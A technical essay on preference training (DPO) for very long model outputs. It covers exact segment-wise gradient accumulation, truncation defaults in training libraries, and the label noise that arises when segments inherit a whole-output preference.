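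After ideal training, $\beta$ times a segment's log-ratio equals the change in value over that segment. Suppose A's value is 1.9 after the opening and 2.0 after the middle, while B's is 0.5 and then 1.5. A is ahead at both points, yet $\beta$ times the margin of the middle segments is 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9. A perfectly trained model would have this negative margin, so a separate loss on the middle would push the model away from the optimum.

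Trainers who collect preferences on segments can avoid this by having both candidates follow the same preceding text. In *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the task is to translate film dialogue so that each line takes about as long to speak as the original. The method samples several translations of a line after a shared prefix containing the chosen translations of all earlier lines, then uses a measure of duration to select the winner and the loser. *DynSess* (2026) applies the same idea to role-playing agents, with a judge choosing between multi-turn continuations of the same conversation.

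*SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social dialogue, derives the loss differently, with a normalizing term that does not depend on the conversation so far. That term then cancels if the two segments have the same number of turns, so *SDPO* selects segments of equal length. But none of these methods can provide a shared history for two finished reports that have only their prompt in common.

### Exact accumulation, step by step

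Adding up the margin across segments before applying $\sigma$ keeps the original target and compares only complete reports. Zou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *360-LLaMA-Factory*, do this for a text spread over several GPUs by first adding up each output's log-probabilities under each of the two models, then computing one loss from the totals. The sum also has to pass gradients back correctly. In their tests, PyTorch's ordinary function for summing across GPUs made the gradients too small by a factor equal to the number of GPUs.

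StreamBP follows the same rule on a single GPU, one piece after another. With the margins above, it would go like this:

1. Set the running margin and the running gradient to zero.
2. Process the openings of A and B. Add 30 to the running margin and $\nabla m_1$ to the running gradient, then discard the intermediate values.
3. Process the middles. The running margin falls to 20, and the running gradient becomes $\nabla m_1 + \nabla m_2$.
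4. Process the endings. The margin stays at 20, and the gradient gains $\nabla m_3$.
5. Multiply the running gradient once by $-\beta\,\sigma(-2)$, which is −0.0119.

A program that scaled the opening's gradient as soon as it was ready would use 0.047, the factor for a margin of 30.

The actual software performs these steps at the model's output layer, which turns the internal state at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Luo and colleagues process 100 positions at a time in this layer. The correctly scaled gradient then passes down through the other layers. Within each layer, the program recomputes the intermediate values in pieces, which were 500 positions long in the tests of maximum length.

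StreamBP makes room for longer texts and also processes them faster. At 24,000 tokens, the length of report A, one backpropagation run on a 4-billion-parameter model took 21.2 seconds with StreamBP and 24.3 with gradient checkpointing. At 6,000 tokens, StreamBP was slightly slower. The time is saved in attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. Because a language model relates each token only to earlier ones, the standard computation discards about half of the comparisons it makes between positions. StreamBP skips those comparisons.

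Luo and colleagues also compared the gradients with those of ordinary backpropagation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two differed by 0.04% on average. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, both methods had rounding errors of about 6.6% in the transformer layers, so cutting the computation into pieces added no noticeable error.

StreamBP must still store the model, its gradients, the input to every layer at every position, and the keys and values of the current layer. Memory use therefore still grows with length, but more slowly. The published version doesn't support multimodal models or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, though Luo and colleagues expect both to be simple extensions. Very small pieces also slow StreamBP down, because the GPU must reload the same weights for each one.

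SeCO, the exact method in *Training Long-Context LLMs Efficiently via Chunk-wise Optimization*, runs the whole network on one chunk at a time. It first runs a forward pass over all chunks and keeps only their keys and values. Then it works backwards from the last chunk, recomputing each one and passing gradients to the keys and values of the chunks before it. The recomputation adds an estimated 33% to the computation. A DPO version could compute the margin during the forward pass, so the shared factor would be ready before the backward pass.

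The keys and values then take up the most memory. In one example from Li and colleagues' *Out of the Memory Barrier*, they take 64 gigabytes for a context of 256,000 tokens, which works out at about 6 gigabytes for a 24,000-token report. Li and colleagues move the keys and values to the computer's main memory until the GPU needs them. Each further 10,000 tokens then takes only 10 megabytes of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) also stores the key-value caches in main memory and reads them back for each group of chunks.

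The shared factor also lets a trainer handle the two reports one after the other. *TeleBoost* separates their backward passes for this reason. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, reports that running separate forward passes and computing the reference log-probabilities in advance saved memory and left the training loss nearly unchanged. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the reference model can't change during the run if its log-probabilities are computed in advance.

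*Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves time by backpropagating through only one of the two outputs. The method computes both log-ratios, picks an output by coin toss and doubles its gradient, which gives the full gradient on average. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training time fell from 188 to 128 minutes and mean accuracy on seven benchmarks from 58.3% to 58.1%.

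They also tested how much memory a trainer saves by leaving tokens out of the loss. In their setup, most of the saving required no loss of training signal. Computing vocabulary scores only at the positions that count toward the loss saved 8.9 gigabytes with every response token still included. Randomly dropping 40% of those tokens saved only another 0.6 gigabytes.

### The wrong conditional distribution

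All of this assumed that each segment kept its preceding text. Write $y^{(1)}$ for a report's opening and $y^{(2)}$ for its middle. A trainer who feeds in the middle with only the prompt replaces

$$\log \pi(y^{(2)} \mid x, y^{(1)}) \quad \text{with} \quad \log \pi(y^{(2)} \mid x).$$

Both expressions cover the same words, but the one on the right gives the probability of writing them straight after the user's request, as if the report started in the middle. Nobody wants the model to do that. So even if the segment's label is correct, the update changes the wrong conditional distribution, and any effect on the intended one depends on how the model generalizes. Exact accumulation can't fix this, because the log-ratios of isolated segments no longer add up to the log-ratio of the report.

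At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical and lack the same context, so every margin is zero and every factor is 0.5, just as with the full text. The gradients already differ from those for the full text, so the initial loss does not reveal the effect of cutting.

In *KV-Fold*, Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing text changes the probabilities. They cut book passages of 16,384 tokens into chunks of 256 and computed Qwen2.5-7B's loss per token. At the end of the passages, the loss was about 0.5 higher when the model read each chunk in isolation than when it had the full text. The earlier text therefore made the actual next token about 1.6 times as likely, as a geometric average. The loss would increase less with segments of 8,000 tokens, since most of their tokens would still have thousands of others before them.

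An average also hides the tokens that depend entirely on earlier text. Nadali and colleagues planted a fact in an early chunk and asked about it in a later one. The model answered all 80 questions correctly with the full text and none when it had only the chunk with the question. A sentence in report A about "the second of these estimates" likewise depends on earlier text.

Passing the keys and values of earlier chunks to each new chunk also gave 80 correct answers out of 80, and it closed 92% of the gap in loss. In principle it should close the whole gap, because a model that only looks backwards computes the same keys and values for a passage regardless of what follows it. Higher numerical precision barely reduced the remaining gap, which Nadali and colleagues attribute to a stable shift in how attention operates. A quirk of the implementation seems more likely to me than a limit of the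 method, because the gradients of StreamBP and SeCO closely match those of ordinary training.

### What carried state approximates

State is whatever a segment receives from the text before it, and keys and values are one way to carry it. Methods of carrying state differ in how accurate they make the segment's probability and in whether the gradient flows back into the earlier text.

| What the segment receives | Probability of the segment | Gradient through earlier text |
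| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Wrong | None |
| Sampled pieces of earlier text | Approximate | Through the sampled pieces |
| A short tail of keys and values | Correct only for a model that also writes this way | Limited to recent segments |
| All keys and values, held constant | Correct | None |
| All keys and values, random chunks trained | Correct | Estimated |
| All keys and values, all chunks trained | Correct | Exact |

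Holding the earlier keys and values constant is an attractive compromise because the trainer needs only a forward pass over the earlier text and the margin is still correct. However, the gradient loses the part that would change how the model represents earlier text to help with later text. The model could learn to make better use of its representation of the estimates when it criticizes them, but it would not learn to represent them in a way that is more useful for that criticism.

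SpaCO, a companion to SeCO that trains up to three times as fast, recovers some of this missing gradient. It runs forward through the whole text but backpropagates through only a random selection of chunks. Each time the gradient passes from one chunk to another, SpaCO scales it up to make up for the paths that the selection cut. This correction assumes that the selection is fairly large. If it contains only one chunk, there are no paths between chunks left to scale up.

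In *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) carry a fixed-size tail of each segment into the next, along with selected older keys and values that they hold constant. In the setting that worked best, gradients from the loss on a third segment flow through the state produced by the second segment but no further. They prove that the resulting gradient is exact for an objective that already includes these cuts. The method therefore suits a model that will also write under the same limits. If a model instead wrote reports A and B with full access to its earlier text, the method would compute their probabilities under a different writing process from the one that produced them.

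The least demanding approximation drops most of the text but keeps the original positions of what remains. *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences* (Karypis, McAuley and Karypis, 2023) samples pieces of a long document, joins them into a short training sequence and keeps each token's original position number. This trains the model to relate distant positions while using only as much memory as a short text. Models with one older kind of position encoding reached 87% of the performance they got from training on sequences twice as long.

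Like SpaCO and the fixed-size tail, Karypis and colleagues' method was tested on next-token prediction, so its drawbacks in preference training are unknown. With correct position numbers, the model could place the sentence about "the second of these estimates" 16,000 tokens into the report, but the estimates themselves could still be missing from its input.

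## How much is lost by training only on the beginning?

Truncation that keeps the beginning preserves context, so it loses only the preference signal in the part that was cut. That loss would be small if the opening were usually enough to tell which output is better. Experiments on chat answers suggest that it often is, even when only about the first 40% of the text is kept.

### What training libraries do

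Hugging Face's DPO software is part of TRL, an open-source library. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, Unsloth and Axolotl, which have thousands of users between them, build directly on TRL's trainers, so changing a default in TRL immediately causes problems for others.

One such default sets which end of a long text is kept. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from before version 0.29 gives the same 1,024-token limit, but the software then kept the end. By August 2026, when version 1.10.0 was the latest stable release, Hugging Face had changed the default to keep the beginning and planned to remove the old option in version 2.0.0. The same training script with default settings could therefore train on opposite ends of a long output, depending on the version. For report A with a 500-token prompt, the new default keeps the prompt and the first 524 tokens (about 2%) of the report, while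 the old default kept only the report's last 1,024 tokens.

Keeping the end could also leave no text to train on, as jdebaer reported for version 0.16.0 in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*. Training software adds filler tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all of them are equally long, and the last 1,024 positions of a very short answer could be all filler.

In March 2026, *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (albertvillanova, 2026) proposed removing the choice of which end to keep, because it added complexity for behavior that was rarely used or possibly undesirable. Another maintainer checked other libraries and found that keeping the end was seldom the default and often not available. The maintainer added that searching the research literature would take longer and probably lead to the same conclusion. The developers' reasons had little to do with where in a response preferences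 are decided. They closed the proposal but kept the idea of retiring the option, and they discussed adding a mode that drops overlong examples.

Practice elsewhere varies. EasyDeL's *dpo config* still keeps the end by default. The training software of Cerebras, a chip company, shortens the prompt first, then cuts the end of the response, and skips the example if that isn't enough. Hugging Face warns in its guide to saving memory that truncation may discard important tokens at the end.

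### Training on the first half, or less

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on how much is lost by truncating answers. They cut both answers in each pair to the first 50, 40, 33 or 25% of their tokens, kept the original label and trained on what was left. They hypothesized that the evidence for which answer is better is concentrated in the early tokens.

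Qi and colleagues first trained reward models, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and three public preference datasets (Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow). They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. They also added a fourth dataset, SHP, whose answers and preferences come from people instead of AI models, to check whether the pattern came from the way language models write. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

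| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Training on the first half of each answer matched, or nearly matched, training on full answers on all four datasets. With the deepest cut, performance dropped least on the human-written answers, so the pattern isn't limited to text written by language models. A separate test on UltraFeedback used one reward model for each of four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with full answers, 88.25% with the first half and 70.5% with the first tenth.

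Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Gain over the untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.45 | – |
| Full answers | 24.90 | 3.45 |
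| First 50% | 25.19 | 3.74 |
| First 40% | 24.85 | 3.40 |
| First 33% | 23.51 | 2.06 |
| First 25% | 21.13 | −0.32 |

Qi and colleagues call the effect of truncation minimal, which is fair only for the first two cuts. Full training gained just 3.45 points. Keeping a third of each answer lost 40% of that gain, and keeping a quarter lost all of it. The differences are also small for a test of 805 prompts, where a win rate near 25% has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. Comparing models on the same prompts reduces that error, but the 0.29-point lead from training on half of each answer instead of all of it means very little.

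### What the totals hide

The reward models' overall scores were steady, but their scores in individual categories changed a lot, and in opposite directions. Training on the first half of each Skywork answer lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Chat category from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised accuracy on Reasoning, which covers maths and code, from 70.4% to 77.7%. Training on the first third lowered Chat accuracy to 58.7%, most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. The 6-point improvement on RLHFlow comes entirely from Reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7% while the other three categories moved by 2.5 points or less.

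Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise. That could explain a small improvement, but it's hard to see why deleting half of every training answer would raise reasoning accuracy by 24 points unless something else was wrong with the full-length run. They report one score per setting and no error bars, so some of these differences may be variation between training runs.

The test also doesn't show how much the endings matter. A reward model trained on openings still scores complete answers in the benchmark. It may have learned from the openings to detect factual errors or clumsy sentences, and then detected the same faults near the end. In that case, high accuracy would show that openings are enough to learn from, even if the endings decide many of the comparisons.

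### Where DPO changes the model

Qi and colleagues also compared a Llama 3 model trained with DPO to its reference model, using 1,000 prompts. They estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position. It was high for the first tokens and fell sharply over the 500 positions they plotted. They then used the DPO model to write only the first part of each answer and the reference model to write the rest. For the same total divergence, these answers had a higher reward than answers written entirely by a blend of the two models.

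In chat, a good opening can lead an unchanged model to a good answer. If the DPO model opens with the right claim, the reference model will often go on to support it. It makes sense that later tokens would change less, because the earlier ones already constrain them.

However, the divergence shows what training changed, which isn't necessarily what the judges cared about. In the workshop version of the paper, Qi and colleagues add that DPO itself may be unable to learn preferences beyond the first tokens. If so, truncated training would match full training because full training was already failing to use the endings. The remedy would be a method that learns better from the late tokens, which is impossible if they are cut off.

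A low divergence per token can also add up. Suppose it were 0.35, the top of the plotted scale, for the first 100 tokens of a 24,000-token report and 0.01 for the rest. The first 100 tokens would contribute 35 to the total, and the rest would contribute 239.

### Early tokens or equal lengths?

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, made similar cuts and found a different reason they can help. Their method, POET, shortens the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they compared it with proportional cuts like those of Qi and colleagues. They also tried both methods with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the equal-length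 columns, they first cut each pair to equal length, and the share is how much of the resulting answers they kept.

| Share kept | DPO, proportional | DPO, equal length | SimPO, proportional | SimPO, equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 14.1 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 19.9 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 24.9 | 17.0 | 26.1 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 24.5 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 24.2 |

With DPO, training on even the first quarter of each answer worked better than training on the full text. This supports Qi and colleagues less strongly than it appears to, because cutting the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one alone nearly doubled the win rate. With SimPO, keeping the same fraction of every answer made results worse at every ratio.

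Length bias would explain much of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, notes that chosen answers are often significantly longer than rejected ones, partly because AI judges prefer longer answers. The models' developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in part of their data. DPO's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the extra tokens in a longer chosen answer make it easy for the model to increase the margin without learning anything about quality. Cutting both answers by the same proportion also reduces the difference in length. If the chosen answer has 1,000 tokens and the rejected one has 600, keeping half of each reduces the difference from 400 tokens to 200. SimPO has less to gain from this because it already averages over length.

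A comparison in the same paper separates the effects of length and position more directly. SamPO, an earlier method, counters length bias by computing the reward from a random subset of tokens from anywhere in the answer. It raised DPO's win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%, close to POET's 24.7%. D²PO, which gives tokens beyond position 200 less than 2% of the weight of the first, reached only 15.1%. In this setting, most of the benefit seems to come from removing the length difference, and training on the beginning adds a little. The beginning may matter more with SimPO, where SamPO did not help and POET gained 4.2 points. TRL has a setting with the same purpose as POET that leaves tokens beyond the shorter answer's length out of the DPO loss.

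Equal lengths don't always help either. With POET, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. Its answers also became 19% shorter, and Arena-Hard's win rate wasn't corrected for length, so quality may have fallen less than the win rate suggests.

Some kinds of words can also carry more of the preference signal than others. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removed the most frequent tokens from a sample of answers and had a reward model choose between the shortened answers in each pair. The model's choice matched the human label in 61.4% of pairs, more than when it was given only the frequent tokens. If the informative words are spread through a text, no cutoff will capture them all.

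### When the label survives the cut

POET rests on a theorem that training on equal-length openings leads to the same ideal model as training on full answers, provided that the comparison between openings counts both the reward earned so far and the value of the text still to come. A preference between whole outputs doesn't supply that comparison. The trainer reuses the whole-output label for the openings, assuming that the better answer also has the better opening.

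Xiao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They cut both answers at the same position, had a model complete each opening several times and scored the completions with a reward model. The score gap between chosen and rejected openings appeared early and grew with length, but more and more slowly. In three settings, the ranking stayed the same in 91.4%, 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs after POET shortened the longer answer.

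Reversing the ranking of even a few pairs may do harm. In three settings with SimPO, POET raised the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points where 98.5% and 98.9% of pairs kept their ranking, but lowered it by 2.8 points where 93.8% did. That last setting also had the smallest quality difference between chosen and rejected answers, so the reversals may not be the only cause.

Truncation works best when the opening shows which response is better. A refusal, for example, is usually visible in the first few words, and on a safety dataset POET raised the share of harmful requests that a Mistral model handled safely from 45.2% to 82.1%. Xiao and colleagues warn that the method may not apply when the decisive part comes at the end, as with the final answer to a maths problem.

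### From a chat answer to a 24,000-token report

Both sets of experiments mostly used ordinary chat answers, which tend to state their main point first. In Qi and colleagues' example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, each answer gives a number in its first sentence and then explains the choice. A research report, however, may reach its main finding after 20,000 tokens, and a judge may reject it because the conclusion contradicts a table in the middle.

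Proportional cuts also work differently from a fixed window. The 8,000-token window leaves room for 31% of each report. Even if the DPO results carried over unchanged to long outputs, 31% would still fall between the cut that lost 40% of the benefit and the cut that lost all of it. TRL's default limit would keep 2%, far less than in any of these experiments. A fixed window does have the advantage of cutting both reports to the same length, which removes the length bias.

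Another weakness is that the benchmarks also consist mainly of short answers. A model that has learned to write good openings will score well on them if the judge gives weight to the same early features that the training rewarded. Qi and colleagues likewise warn that training on truncated data, which they call "shallow alignment", may improve the metrics while moving models further from human values.

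Some of what the model should learn also never appears in the opening. If reports A and B share their first 7,500 tokens and differ only later, the truncated texts are identical, so the margin is always zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. No token beyond the cutoff enters the loss, so the model can improve its endings only by generalizing from openings. That could work for clear prose or careful use of sources, which matter throughout, and for any other quality for which reports with strong openings also tend to have strong endings. It is much less likely to work for drawing a conclusion from 20,000 tokens of evidence, keeping the last section consistent with the second, or knowing when to stop.

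A better test would use pairs of long reports with defects planted at known depths, such as 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. One model would train on the complete pairs through exact accumulation, and another would train only on the first 8,000 tokens of each report. Judges would then score the openings and late sections of the models' new reports separately.

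## Which segments get the wrong credit when all inherit one label?

Splitting uses the text that truncation throws away, but some segments will inherit the wrong label. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem within ordinary answers, where DPO makes false sentences in a preferred answer more likely and true sentences in a rejected answer less likely.

Suppose again that each segment is trained on with all its earlier text as context, which keeps the label problem separate from lost context. Wrong labels would do limited harm if their effects cancelled out over many pairs. A simple model shows when they do.

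### The label as a noisy measurement

Suppose that a report's quality is the sum of its segments' qualities, and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let $d$ be the quality of one segment of A minus the quality of the segment at the same position in B, and let $R$ be the sum of these differences over all the other segments. The judge prefers A with probability $\sigma(d+R)$, so for a trainer who wants to know $d$, $R$ is noise in the verdict.

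$R$ varies from pair to pair. If it has mean $\mu$, variance $s^2$ and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the probability that A's segment gets the label "chosen" is

$$P(\text{chosen}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d+R)\big] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{d+\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

The average has no exact formula. The approximation replaces $\sigma$ with a cumulative normal curve that has the same slope at zero, takes the average, and then converts the result back to $\sigma$. It is accurate to about one percentage point in the cases below. These figures follow from the assumptions, and no experiment has measured them.

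Suppose first that the other segments are even on average ($\mu = 0$), regardless of this segment's quality, and that each adds 1 to the variance. A report with 8 segments then has $s^2 = 7$. The table gives the results, and its last row shows a different kind of case.

| True difference $d$ | Segments per report | Rest of the report | Labeled "chosen" | Difference learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
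| 1 | 1 | none | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | even on average | 68% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | even on average | 63% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 32 | even on average | 57% | 0.28 |
| −1 | 8 | even on average | 37% | −0.52 |
| −1 | 8 | better by 3 on average | 74% | 1.03 |

The last column shows what training with a separate loss on such segments would produce given unlimited data. That loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m_i)$ equals the share of "chosen" labels, which means $\beta m_i$ equals the log-odds of that share.

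In the first five rows, the better segment gets the right label more often than not, so the signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. Measuring how far above 50% this happens, with the same relative precision, takes about 4 times as many independent labels with 8 segments as with one, and about 14 times as many with 32. The eight labels from one pair aren't independent, because they are copies of a single verdict.

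### Random errors average out

Theory and experiment both suggest that preference training can tolerate many random errors. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyzed DPO and similar losses when every label has the same chance of being flipped, regardless of the text. For a simplified model with one-token answers, they prove that the error rate on new pairs stays near zero if the two kinds of example are well separated and the flip rate is far enough below 50%. With a larger dataset, the flip rate can be closer to 50%. At exactly 50%, the labels carry no information and the trained model does no better than chance.

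The most useful measurements come from video. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of five-second videos one second at a time. Both videos in a pair were altered versions of the same real clip, so each second showed roughly the same action in both. In more than 60% of the pairs, people preferred one video for some seconds and the other video for others, so a single label for the whole video would have been wrong for at least one second.

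They then trained a video generator with different versions of the labels. The loss added up one term per segment, reversing the sign of the term wherever the other video had won that segment, and then applied $\sigma$ once to the sum. The scores below come from an automatic judge on 128 prompts, and higher is better.

| Labels used in training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency |
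| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (pre-trained model) | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 |
| One per segment | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 |
| One per segment, 20% flipped at random | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 |
| One per segment, 40% flipped at random | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 |
| One per video | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 |
| One per video, by majority of its segments | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 |

Even with 40% of the labels flipped, the model did better than the pre-trained model on all three measures. Labels that are right 60% of the time are about as reliable as those for the 8-segment report above, so this result fits the prediction that random errors weaken the signal without reversing it.

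The last row tests whether the gain arose simply because people judged short clips more carefully than long ones. Wu and colleagues took the majority verdict of the segment labels and applied it to the whole video. The result was almost the same as with ordinary whole-video labels, so the gain came from giving each segment its own label. Copying one label to every segment hurt the results about as much as flipping 20% of the segment labels, and hurt visual quality somewhat more. Each result comes from a single training run with a joint loss, so the results don't show what separate segment losses would do.

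Some robotics researchers copy labels on purpose. *SURF* (2022) trains a reward model on pairs of behavior clips, then crops the clips and keeps the original label, assuming that a slight shift or change of length usually wouldn't change a person's preference. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes several shorter crops from each pair to enlarge the dataset. Reusing a label is much safer for a crop that keeps most of a short clip than for one eighth of a long report.

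Many segment pairs will also have no real winner. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for unreliable labels, treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or a tie, because ordinary DPO trains the model to favor one text even when neither is better. If two reports have equally good middles, training on inherited labels still makes one middle more likely and the other less likely. Over many pairs these changes should mostly cancel out, unless the winners' middles share some other trait.

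### When the label points the wrong way

The direction of the signal depends on $d + \mu$, so a bad segment gets the "chosen" label most of the time if it usually appears in reports whose other segments are good enough to outweigh it. In the last row of the first table, the segment is worse by 1, but the other seven are better by 3 in total, or about 0.43 each. The segment gets the "chosen" label 74% of the time, and a separate loss would teach the model to prefer it about as strongly as it should avoid it.

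More data makes the 74% estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The standard error is 1.4 points with 1,000 such pairs and 0.14 points with 100,000.

Corrections for random flips can make the problem worse. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several, including rDPO, which reweights the loss to cancel the effect of wrong labels. Assuming a 20% flip rate, such a correction would turn the observed 74% into an estimated true rate of (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 90%. The correction assumes that errors pull every rate toward 50%, but here they have pushed the rate past 50%.

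Whole-output DPO can avoid this bias, at least in the simple model. A separate loss fits the verdict using one segment alone, so that segment gets credit for whatever tends to accompany it, which is known as omitted-variable bias. The whole-output loss fits the verdict using all the segments together. If quality is the sum of the segments' values, and some of the pairs contain the bad kind of segment without strong segments around it, then with enough data the best fit gives that segment its true difference of −1. This seems to me the best argument for exact accumulation, because more data can correct the errors of the whole-output loss but not those of separate losses.

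A reversal can happen in practice only if some feature of a segment correlates with quality elsewhere in the report. Openings could create such a correlation. If judges decide mainly on the opening, later segments get labels that they hardly influenced. This only makes the labels less informative, unless the openings that win also lead to worse endings. For example, a report that opens with a bold claim may impress the judge but then have to defend the claim with weak evidence, which would all be labeled as chosen.

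Image generators have a similar problem. Their early steps settle the layout and their later steps fill in texture. According to *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025), preferences between finished images mainly reflect layout and composition. Standard training applies the same preference label to every step, so the later steps are trained on labels that mostly reflect layout and composition, not texture.

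In text, length is the best-documented correlate of preference. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. DPO amplified this 5% difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data. The correlation can also run the other way. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more factual answers tend to be shorter, because they leave out false statements, and that DPO exploits this by producing much shorter answers. To prevent this, the paper used only pairs whose lengths differed by 10% or less.

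Park and colleagues corrected for length by adding a term to the loss that is proportional to the difference in length between the two outputs. If the trainer applied this correction to each pair of 8,000-token segments, the term would be zero because the segments are the same length. But their labels would still come from reports of different lengths, so padding and repetition could still earn credit. The trainer would have to compute the correction from the lengths of the full reports.

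Style can get the wrong credit in the same way. In the video study, annotators tended to prefer slow, nearly still clips because fast ones had more visible flaws, such as distorted limbs. On a set of prompts about human action, ordinary DPO lowered the score for amount of motion from 83.7 to 72.6. Making both videos in each pair from the same real clip, so that they moved alike, raised the score to 80.0 with whole-video labels, and adding segment labels raised it to 84.7. Most of the recovery therefore came from removing the correlation between motion and preference from the data.

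### Segments without a fair counterpart

The simple model assumes that $d$ is meaningful, even though segments at the same position in two finished reports follow different text. Cui and colleagues, whose dubbing method gives both candidates the same prefix, argue that comparing such segments isn't "apples-to-apples", and that a verdict on the complete outputs doesn't guide the model toward the best choice at each position.

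One set of experiments tested ordinary DPO on complete translations of 35 lines, with pairs chosen by timing in two ways. The first method sampled 20 complete translations and paired the one with the lowest total timing penalty with the one with the highest. The second built the chosen translation line by line from the best-timed candidates, and the rejected one from the worst-timed. Neither method improved timing for one model translating Chinese into English. Its average penalty was 0.428 before DPO, 0.432 after DPO on the sampled pairs and 0.431 after DPO on the constructed ones. Training with a shared prefix and a separate loss for each line reduced the penalty to 0.283.

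Wrong labels can't explain the failure on the constructed pairs, because every line in the chosen translation had won a comparison at its own position. Cui and colleagues blame the different prefixes and the single loss for the whole translation. The single loss may matter more than they suggest. With a $\beta$ of 0.5 and margins adding up over 35 lines, the common factor could shrink before the model had learned much about any one line. A run with constructed pairs, different prefixes and separate losses would have distinguished the two explanations.

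Image generators also usually handle this problem with separate losses and a shared prefix. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SPO, a method that generates both candidates for a step from the same unfinished image and then predicts which is better.

Reports of different lengths cause a further problem. If A has 24,000 tokens and B has 16,000, A's last segment has no partner. If the trainer drops that segment, the model learns nothing from A's conclusion. Pairing it with an empty text, when A is preferred, raises the probability of everything in it. In an ordinary pair, the updates to features that both texts share largely cancel. For an unpaired segment they don't, so the model learns to still be writing at that point. Training also treats B's earlier stopping point as rejected, which further favors longer outputs.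 When A loses, both effects reverse and favor shorter outputs.

Whole-output DPO includes the same extra text, but giving the unpaired segment a separate loss makes the effect stronger, because that loss keeps pushing on the segment until its own log-ratio is large.

### Qualities that belong to no single segment

Some reasons for a verdict can't be found in any one segment. Suppose the middle of report B puts a cost at 40% of the budget and the conclusion puts it at 60%. The fault is that the two figures disagree, though either might be fine alone.

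Segments trained separately, without the earlier text, can't teach the model to keep a figure consistent. If the winner in many pairs uses the same figure throughout and the loser changes it, with 40% and 60% equally common in both the middle and the conclusion, then each figure appears equally often in chosen and rejected conclusions. The training updates for and against each figure therefore cancel. When the conclusion keeps its preceding text, the model can learn that 40% should follow 40%, though the labels on the middle segments still give it no useful information.

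Multiple-instance learning is a way to learn about parts from a label on the whole. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) describes training examples, or instances, that come in sets called bags, where only the bag has a label. Here, a report is a bag and its segments are the instances. In the classical version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) explains that if the instances are independent, a learner can treat each one as having its bag's label, and the only errors will be negative instances labeled positive.

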